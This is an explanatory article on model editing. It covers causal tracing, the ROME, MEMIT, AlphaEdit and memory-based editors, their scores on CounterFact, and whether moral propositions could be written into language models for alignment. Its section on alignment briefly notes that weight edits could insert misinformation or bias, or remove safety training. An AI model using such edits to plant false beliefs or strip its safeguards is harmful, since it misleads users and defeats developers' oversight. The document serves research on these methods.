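# Writing specific beliefs and values directly into trained neural networks: how well it works

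## What it means to write a belief or a value into a network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its knowledge of the world is stored in billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps and no person writes by hand. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for ways to change one thing in a trained model, such as making it hold that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, while leaving everything else as it was. This field is called model editing or knowledge editing, and most of its work concerns facts that have gone out of date or that the model got wrong. In a smaller and newer literature, researchers ask whether similar techniques could write in propositions about what is good or permitted. If so, these techniques might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend.

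### Networks and how they learn

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. An attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the vector for "in" is updated using the three words before it. A feed-forward step then runs each token's vector separately through a small network. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high one.

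A network's weights are the numbers that fix what each layer does to its input, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements to networks. A standing belief, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and an active judgement would be in the activations. Writing a lasting belief into a network therefore usually means changing its weights.

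Feed-forward layers get special attention because Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat part of each one as a lookup table. A key vector goes in and identifies the subject, and a value vector comes out and carries what the model has learned about that subject. (A value vector has nothing to do with values in the moral sense.)

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The model gains most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller set of documents that the developer has chosen for a purpose. Finetuning is shorter training on examples of desired output, such as good dialogues. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a human rater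 or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The order matters because later stages may alter a proposition that a developer inserted earlier.

Finetuning can adjust every weight, but a variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA might train two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. This trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full finetuning.

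Researchers often look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations, without access to the text, to predict a property such as "true" or "false". Probes can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

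### Four things an edit might change

An edit can aim at any of four targets, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

A factual association links a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower", "located in" and "Rome". An edit has changed the association when the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". This change can be narrow. Meng and colleagues point out that the associations they edit run in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

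A model uses a belief in reasoning when it draws on the proposition to answer a question that doesn't mention it. For example, if a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and someone in Berlin asks how to get to the tower, the model gives a route to Italy. Meng and colleagues write that "Knowing differs from saying" on the project page for their paper, to distinguish this use of a proposition from merely repeating it.

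A stated moral judgement is a model's answer to a moral question. For example, the model may output that keeping a promise matters more than helping more people, or pick the promise-keeping option in a written dilemma.

An edit meant to make a model value keeping promises may change what the model says about promises without changing how it acts. Suppose the model works as an office assistant and has promised one colleague a report by noon. At eleven, three others ask for help that would make the report late, and no one mentions ethics. A model whose conduct has changed will treat the promise as a reason to finish the report, but if the edit changed only its stated judgement, it may drop the report and still explain, when asked, that promises come first.

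Philosophers have long discussed the difference between the last two targets. Chalmers insists on separating beliefs from goals when interpreting an AI system, because a system that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has those refusals as its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a related example, in which two people believe that it will rain but only the one who minds getting wet takes an umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that more true beliefs would help a language model whether it tries to tell the truth or to deceive, but with quite different results.

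Inserting a sentence about promises might teach a model what some people think, or what the assistant is supposed to say, without changing its goals. But a model that has learned from many documents describing how it behaves might come to behave that way. Because of this second possibility, researchers experiment with value-relevant propositions, which are statements about what is good, permitted or valued, or about the model's own conduct.

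### When a model counts as believing something

The most permissive answer considers only behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The strategy works on people, on a chess computer that "knows" it would lose its rook, and to a modest extent on a thermostat. By this standard, an edited model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome if we can predict its behaviour across a wide range of situations by assuming that it does.

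This standard is demanding because Dennett's strategy starts from an ideal of rationality, in which a believer accepts the implications of its beliefs and holds no contradictory ones, and then revises downward as the case requires. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in using a less demanding behavioural test, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. A model playing a part can pass this test. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

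How coherent we should expect a network's beliefs to be after an edit depends on how beliefs are structured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two pictures. In the first, beliefs resemble a map, so moving a mountain north at once changes its distance from the coast and the direction of every path to it. In the second, they resemble a list of sentences, and changing one leaves the others as they were until someone draws the inferences. Editing methods would be far more powerful if the first picture were right. The one-directional associations that Meng and colleagues describe look more like the second.

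Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, and propose criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions the model ought to get right, the beliefs that a probe decodes from the representation are mostly true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model which accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France".
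- Uniformity: the same decoding works across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as for the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation in producing its output. If a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

A planted false fact, taken alone, fails the accuracy criterion. But the criterion applies to the representation as a whole, so the useful question about an edit is whether the model internally marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" the same way it marks things it learned in pretraining. Moral propositions fit the scheme less well. *Are language models rational?* (2024) takes truth to be the standard that distinguishes belief from other mental states, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims, such as whether humans have free will, from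 their accuracy tests because nobody can supply an agreed answer. The sentence about promises has the same problem, so whether a model believes it has to be judged mainly by coherence and use.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether a language model has one set of beliefs. It may be closer to a database, or to a simulator of the many authors it has read, and if it is a simulator, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. They also doubt that a few steps of training on "Eiffel Tower, Rome" resemble revising a belief, since next-token prediction on a fixed body of text never required the model to learn how to revise one. They acknowledge contrary evidence from some experiments, in which models learned more from sources that had proved informative. When an edit fails to spread to related facts, the fault may lie with the method,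 with the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or with the assumption that the model had a belief to revise.

None of this requires settling whether models have minds. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which would be enough for the editing experiments.

### Methods and scores

Prompting puts the proposition in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged, which makes it a useful baseline. Locate-and-edit methods find the layers where a fact seems to be stored and compute a small weight change there. Finetuning trains the model directly on the new answer, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many generated documents, such as articles and reports, in which the proposition is taken for granted.

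Researchers then score the result on four criteria, which the Eiffel Tower makes easy to see.

| Criterion | Example prompt after the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (the prompt used for the edit) | Rome |
| Generalization | "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
| Specificity | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris, as before |
| Downstream consistency | "How do I get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower?" | A route to Italy |

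Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality" in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of the field's pitfalls. They define each as a simple rate, with efficacy being the share of edits for which the edited model's output equals the target answer. Meng and colleagues use a looser score on their own test set of false facts, where an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, P(Rome) > P(Paris). An edit that leaves Rome at 3% and Paris at 2% therefore counts as a success. For specificity, Paris must be more probable than Rome when the question is about a neighbouring subject such as the Louvre. No single score means much alone, since a model that answers "Rome" to every question about a landmark has perfect efficacy.

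Downstream consistency is the hardest of the four to define, because people often cannot say what should follow from a new belief or value. Hase and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learns Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or something else. Similarly, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it there, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there. The promise example leaves even more open, such as whether a doctor on the way to a lunch date should now drive past a road accident. Reasonable people who accept the sentence about promises could disagree, but a consistency test has to pick one answer.

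### What an alignment tool would have to do

Editing is attractive for alignment because it could make changes that are precise, cheap and easy to check. An edit starts from a sentence that a person can read, whereas ordinary training on human ratings alters many behaviours together, and it is hard to tell afterwards what the model learned. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) hoped that such updates could stop morally undesirable outputs without expensive data collection and retraining. They urged researchers to test methods on correcting false or undesirable beliefs, since earlier work had mostly swapped one plausible answer for another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) argued that control over a model's factual beliefs could be useful for safety, provided the edits are more than superficial.

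Meng and colleagues warn that direct editing could also be used to add misinformation or bias to a model. If a small weight change can add a value, another can probably remove it, and Hase and colleagues note that developers may want models to resist weight changes meant to strip out safety training.

To count as an alignment tool, a method would have to do well on tests like the following for propositions about values. Success with facts about landmarks would be encouraging but not sufficient.

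1. The model gives the new answer to the edited prompt and to rewordings of it.
2. Unrelated answers and general abilities stay intact, also after many edits to the same model.
3. The model draws the consequences of the new proposition in questions that never mention it.
4. The proposition survives argument and longer reasoning, and there is evidence from inside the model that it is more than role-play.
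5. The model acts on the proposition when nobody asks about it, including when this costs it something on another goal.
6. The change outlasts later training.
7. A developer can check all this without having to take the model's word for it.

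## How locate-and-edit methods change a stored fact

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a locate-and-edit method finds a layer where the model seems to retrieve the tower's location, computes the output that layer needs for the model to answer "Rome", and changes the layer's weights just enough to produce that output. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as a dominant paradigm in recent work.

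### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues find the layer with a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times. One example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model now has little information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
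3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest from there.

The total effect of the noise is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the indirect effect is large, the activation carries information about the fact, and the noise had destroyed that information. Meng and colleagues measured the indirect effect for every token and layer and averaged the results over 1,000 facts.

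They first did this in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points (the figures are rounded). Restoring activations in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, brought the answer back, as expected, because the model is about to produce it there. Restoring a single activation earlier in the model, around layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, also recovered 8.7 points on average.

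To see which part of the layer mattered, the researchers restored the outputs of feed-forward steps and attention steps separately, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward steps recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention steps recovered only 1.6. When they froze the feed-forward steps at their corrupted values, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. This is consistent with the lookup happening in the feed-forward steps in between.

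Their hypothesis is that when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, feed-forward steps in the middle layers add what the model has learned about the subject to that token's vector. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. Some names differ from the average pattern because the decisive token comes earlier, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit is a separate question, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that it is.

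### A weight matrix as a memory

A feed-forward step has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer one, the key vector k. The second, W, turns the key vector into the value vector v, which the model adds to the vector for that token:

Wk = v

In GPT-2 XL a key vector has 6,400 numbers and a value vector has 1,600, so W contains about 10 million weights. ROME changes only W, in a single layer.

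The matrix W can hold many such pairs. If all the keys were perpendicular to each other and had length 1, we could multiply each value vector by its key vector (every number in one times every number in the other, which gives a grid) and add up the grids. Multiplying this sum by any one key would return exactly that key's value, because the other terms would be zero. But at most 6,400 keys can be perpendicular to each other, and a model has many more associations than that. Its keys therefore overlap, and W can only fit the pairs approximately.

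Meng and colleagues assume that the pretrained weight matrix W minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V are their values. All the associations share these weights, so adding a new one risks altering the others.

### ROME's update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes the matrix W′ that keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible while satisfying W′k* = v* exactly for the new one. This is a textbook least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is:

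W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one.
- k* is the key vector for the subject, and v* is a value vector that makes the model give the new answer.
- v* − Wk* is the gap between the output we want and the output W now gives.
- C is KKᵀ, which records how common each direction is among the keys and which coordinates tend to be large together. Nobody has the full K from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C (up to a constant, which cancels out) from 100,000 keys that they collect while the model processes Wikipedia articles.
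- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, which scales the change so that k* gets exactly v*.

The change to the weight matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. This leaves a trace that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

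The update changes the output for other keys too. For any key k, the output moves by

s × (v* − Wk*), where s = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s is the share of the edit that applies to k. It equals 1 for k*. Ideally, it would also be close to 1 for keys from rewordings of the edited prompt and close to 0 for keys for other facts.

To obtain k\*, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after each of a few dozen short random texts, take the model's key vector at the name's last token each time, and average the results. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1 on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts.

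The researchers find v\* by gradient descent. They replace the layer's output at the name's last token with a trial vector and adjust that vector for at most 20 steps, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The search minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is −log P(Rome) for the edited prompt, again averaged over random prefixes. The second penalizes any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. This penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

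Choosing v* is delicate because it can affect other facts about the Eiffel Tower. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so at the word "Tower" the model has not yet processed "is in the city of". The key therefore represents the Eiffel Tower in general, and v* has to carry everything this layer contributes about the tower. Neither term in the search explicitly protects facts such as its height or its builder.

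The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL one at a time, and ROME reached 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalization and 75.4% specificity, down from 78.1% specificity before editing. Editing a fact also changed some related outputs. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. Presumably the new value vector contained information about Scotland, which later layers could use like any other information about the island.

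*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) examined those later layers by comparing GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after successful edits. Attention in the middle-to-late layers provided most of the push towards the new answer, while attention and feed-forward steps together suppressed the old one. This fits the idea that attention picks up what the edited layer has written.

### A two-dimensional example

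Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The memory then returns every key unchanged. We want the key k* = (1, 0) to return v* = (0, 1) instead.

Wk* is currently (1, 0), so the gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). The scaling number is 1, so L is also (−1, 1). Multiplying L by the row (1, 0) gives a change with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this change to W gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

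| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 60% |

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so the edit has no effect on it. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key and gets 60% of the change. That may be too little to make the model answer "Rome" if the key comes from "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?", but if it comes from a question about the Louvre, there should be no change at all. The change is the same size in both cases because it depends only on the overlap. An edit can therefore generalize well and remain specific only if the model's keys for rewordings are already close to k* and its keys for other facts are far from it.

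A more realistic C changes how much the edit affects other keys. Suppose the two coordinates of ordinary keys tend to be large together, so C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The share for a key (a, b) is then a − 0.5b. The key (0.6, 0.8), which points in a common direction, now gets only 20% of the change. The key (0, 1), which points in a rarer direction, gets −50% instead of nothing. This improves specificity on average, since fewer keys lie in rare directions. But if (0.6, 0.8) was the key for the reworded question about the tower, that question now gets little of the intended change.

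### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its performance soon declines with repeated edits. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it worked well for about 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method designed to insert thousands of facts at once.

MEMIT gives up the demand that the new pairs hold exactly, and instead minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ are the values they should return, the change to W is:

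Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the differences between the wanted and current outputs, as v* − Wk* did for a single fact. C is now an average over sampled keys, and λ, typically about 15,000, sets the weight given to the old associations. In the two-dimensional example, if λC is the identity matrix, the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old output and the new one. A smaller λ would bring this output closer to the target but change the outputs for other keys more.

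The other difference is that MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer thus contributes about equally, and no single matrix has to change much.

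After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. ROME scored about 50% on all three, which is no better than guessing, because these scores only measure which of two answers the model finds more probable. With few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

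### The objective that ROME and MEMIT share

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that the two methods solve nearly the same problem, which they call the preservation-memorization objective. With the columns of K₀ as the keys to preserve, MEMIT chooses W′ to minimize

λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

The first term is preservation: old keys should return the same values as before. The second is memorization: new keys should return their new values. ROME minimizes only the preservation term and requires memorization to hold exactly, with W′k* = v*.

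Gupta and colleagues tested how much the choice between ROME's exact fit and MEMIT's approximate one matters in practice. They restricted both methods to one layer and made 1,000 single edits on each of three models, using a more stable implementation of ROME. The overall scores were almost identical: 92.34 for both on GPT-J, 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 91.69 for ROME and 90.86 for MEMIT on Llama 2 7B. They also derived EMMET, a version of ROME that fits a whole batch of facts exactly, and it performed much like MEMIT with batches of up to 10,000. The choice of fit therefore makes little difference. Spreading the change over several layers helped with very large batches on two of the three models.

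In the objective, memorization corresponds to efficacy and preservation to specificity, but nothing corresponds to downstream consistency. Generalization enters only through the random prefixes and the hope that rewordings produce similar keys. If a model edited this way gives a sensible route from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that result comes from how the rest of the network uses the new value vector.

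### AlphaEdit: a change that vanishes on preserved keys

MEMIT trades preservation against memorization. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this tradeoff by allowing only changes that don't affect the outputs for preserved keys. They multiply the update Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix W + ΔP then satisfies (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ for any Δ, so every preserved key gives the same output as before.

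They collect K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix has a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the preserved keys use that direction. P keeps the part of a vector that lies in unused directions and deletes the rest. The change that AlphaEdit adds to W is:

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here Kₚ holds the keys of all earlier edits, which AlphaEdit is also designed not to disturb, and I is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes. MEMIT's formula for sequential editing is the same except that it has no P and has K₀K₀ᵀ in place of I, a difference of about one line of code.

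If (0.6, 0.8) is a preserved key in the two-dimensional example, the only unused direction is the perpendicular one, (0.8, −0.6). Without the penalty on large changes, the new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends the edited key (1, 0) to the intended output (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But the output for (0, 1), which was not on the preserved list and which ROME left unchanged, now shifts by −75% of the change made to the edited key's output. If we add (0, 1) to the list, every direction is in use, P is zero and no edit is possible.

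Gupta and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ is invertible once the number of independent preserved keys reaches the length of a key vector (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), and that this is always the case in practice. An invertible matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so no direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues deal with this by treating every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. The proof that preserved knowledge stays intact therefore holds only approximately in the method as they run it.

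It works much better than its predecessors all the same. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, in batches of 100, to Meta's Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Specificity still fell by more than 20 points. CounterFact tests specificity on close neighbours of the edited subject. Their keys may not be in the Wikipedia sample and may lie partly in directions in which P allows changes.

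Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the Llama 3 experiment and got the same three scores to within about a point. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy, but it failed on two other small models, reaching 48.9% on Phi-3 (from 46.4% before editing) and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan tentatively attribute the Gemma-2 failure to how the model rescales the output of each feed-forward step before adding it to the token's vector, since AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged. For Phi-3, they suspect an unusual layout of the weight matrices. Because AlphaEdit depends this much on the details of a network, it needs to be tested again on each new model family.

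### Learned editors and outside memories

Some editors, such as MEND, change a fact without first locating it. MEND, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network to produce the edits. This network takes the gradient for the new fact, which is the direction in which ordinary finetuning would move the weights, and converts it into a more targeted weight change. According to Meng and colleagues, training the network takes hours to days, after which each edit takes about a tenth of a second. On GPT-2 XL, MEND had 99.1% efficacy on CounterFact but only 65.4% generalization and 37.9% specificity. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, generalization rose to 97.0% but specificity dropped to 5.5%, so the edited model also gave the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject.

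SERAC (2022) leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores edits in an external memory and sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, a similar method built for long sequences of edits. LightEdit stores each new fact as text. When a question comes in, it retrieves the most similar facts and uses a small classifier to select the relevant ones. LightEdit then adds those facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. If the classifier selects nothing, the model answers normally. On CounterFact, LightEdit had 99.7% efficacy, 81.4% generalization and 97.8% specificity, while AlphaEdit had 71.4%, 64.1% and 53.3% in the same comparison.

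Cao and colleagues take a third approach with MEGA, which alters activations while the model is running, and only when a detector classifies the question as being about an edited fact. In their tests of 120 single edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA generalized better than ROME (93% against 80%) with about the same specificity.

These memory-based methods avoid most of the damage that changing weights can do, but the new belief isn't stored in the model's weights, so deleting the memory or switching off the detector restores the original model. For values, it is also hard to decide when to consult the memory. A classifier can easily recognise a question about the Eiffel Tower, but to recognise that a busy morning in an office involves the importance of promises, it would already need much of the moral judgement that the edit was meant to supply.

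### The strongest editors of 2025 and 2026

AlphaEdit has become the method that new methods try to outperform, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still used it as a baseline in September 2026. Most newer weight-editing methods are designed to keep working over longer sequences of edits.

*UltraEdit* (2025) removes the need for a trained editor network, a marked subject or outside memory. It computes each weight change in one step, normalizing its calculations with statistics that it updates as edits arrive. It scaled to 2 million edits and ran more than seven times faster than earlier leading methods, with less than a quarter of their memory use. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that UltraEdit outperformed AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B in efficacy, generalization and specificity.

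*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) presents RLSEdit, which maintains a running least-squares solution and returns to penalizing interference with old knowledge, rather than trying to rule it out as AlphaEdit does. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, RLSEdit had the best score on all five CounterFact measures. *BetaEdit* (2026) keeps AlphaEdit's projection idea and still worked in one setting where AlphaEdit, MEMIT and three other editors all scored zero.

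Liu and colleagues instead change the search for v*. They add small random offsets to the vectors of the edited prompt to simulate many neighbouring facts, and require the model's predictions for these to stay the same. The module can be added to existing editors, and it made their edits more specific without lowering efficacy.

These papers use different models, batch sizes and numbers of edits, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. Among weight editors, UltraEdit, RLSEdit and BetaEdit look strongest over long sequences of edits, though *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every weight editor it tested eventually declined. If the weights don't have to change, external memories such as LightEdit look stronger on the standard scores.

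### What the format demands

These methods can only edit facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a subject because they read the key at the last token of its name. They need a relation to write the prompt used in the search for v*, and a short object because that search raises the probability of particular words. Each pair of subject and relation can have only one object, so a batch can't make Michael Jordan both a baseball player and a footballer.

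In their MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues write that this approach does not cover spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematical and linguistic knowledge, knowledge of how to do things, or even symmetric relations. An edit works in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the reversed sentence, which starts from Seattle, because the key for that sentence comes from a different name.

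Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute this one-way behaviour to reading from left to right. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. In these models, the key forms at whichever name is visible and already contains the wording of the relation. Their editor therefore writes two associations from one statement, one keyed to the subject and one to the new object. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three points.

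"Keeping a promise matters more than helping more people" can be put into this format, with "keeping a promise" as the subject, "matters more than" as the relation and "helping more people" as the object. Researchers have edited moral judgements this way. ROME would read k* at the word "promise". But the office assistant from the earlier example, who has agreed to deliver a report by noon, may never come across that word. Its key vectors would come from words like "report", "noon" and "help", and the edit's effect would depend on how much those vectors overlap with k*. The edit might well have a larger effect on a programmer's question about JavaScript promises, which are placeholders for results that are not ready yet.

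## Whether a belief can be changed at one place in the weights

There are three reasons to think that changing one or a few weight matrices has limited effect. The first is about where models store facts, the second about the key vectors that editing methods depend on, and the third about what else a model should believe once it accepts a new fact. All three come from work on facts, so applying them to moral propositions is mostly inference.

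### Where the fact is and where the edit works

The argument for locating a fact before editing it has three premises: the model stores the fact in particular layers, causal tracing finds those layers, and edits work best in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the third premise on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact, the researchers ran causal tracing on the feed-forward steps, five layers at a time. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If the probability rose from 2% to 51%, the score was 0.5, because the edit gained 49 of a possible 98 percentage points.

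Contrary to the premise, edits generally did not score higher where tracing found more of the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between edit scores and tracing results was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain, so the result could be a ceiling effect. But the researchers got similar results when they scored rewordings and neighbouring facts, and when they edited with MEMIT or finetuning. They also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer when noise hides the subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional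 3.2% of the variation.

Information about the tower builds up over many layers, so a large enough addition at one of them may outweigh what the others supply. This could explain why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact. The paper's hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The researchers find this puzzling, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model. If the hypothesis is right, though, a successful edit may outweigh the old information about Paris without removing it.

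The layer that causal tracing identifies can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. The mismatch between tracing and editing may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working in layers where tracing found less.

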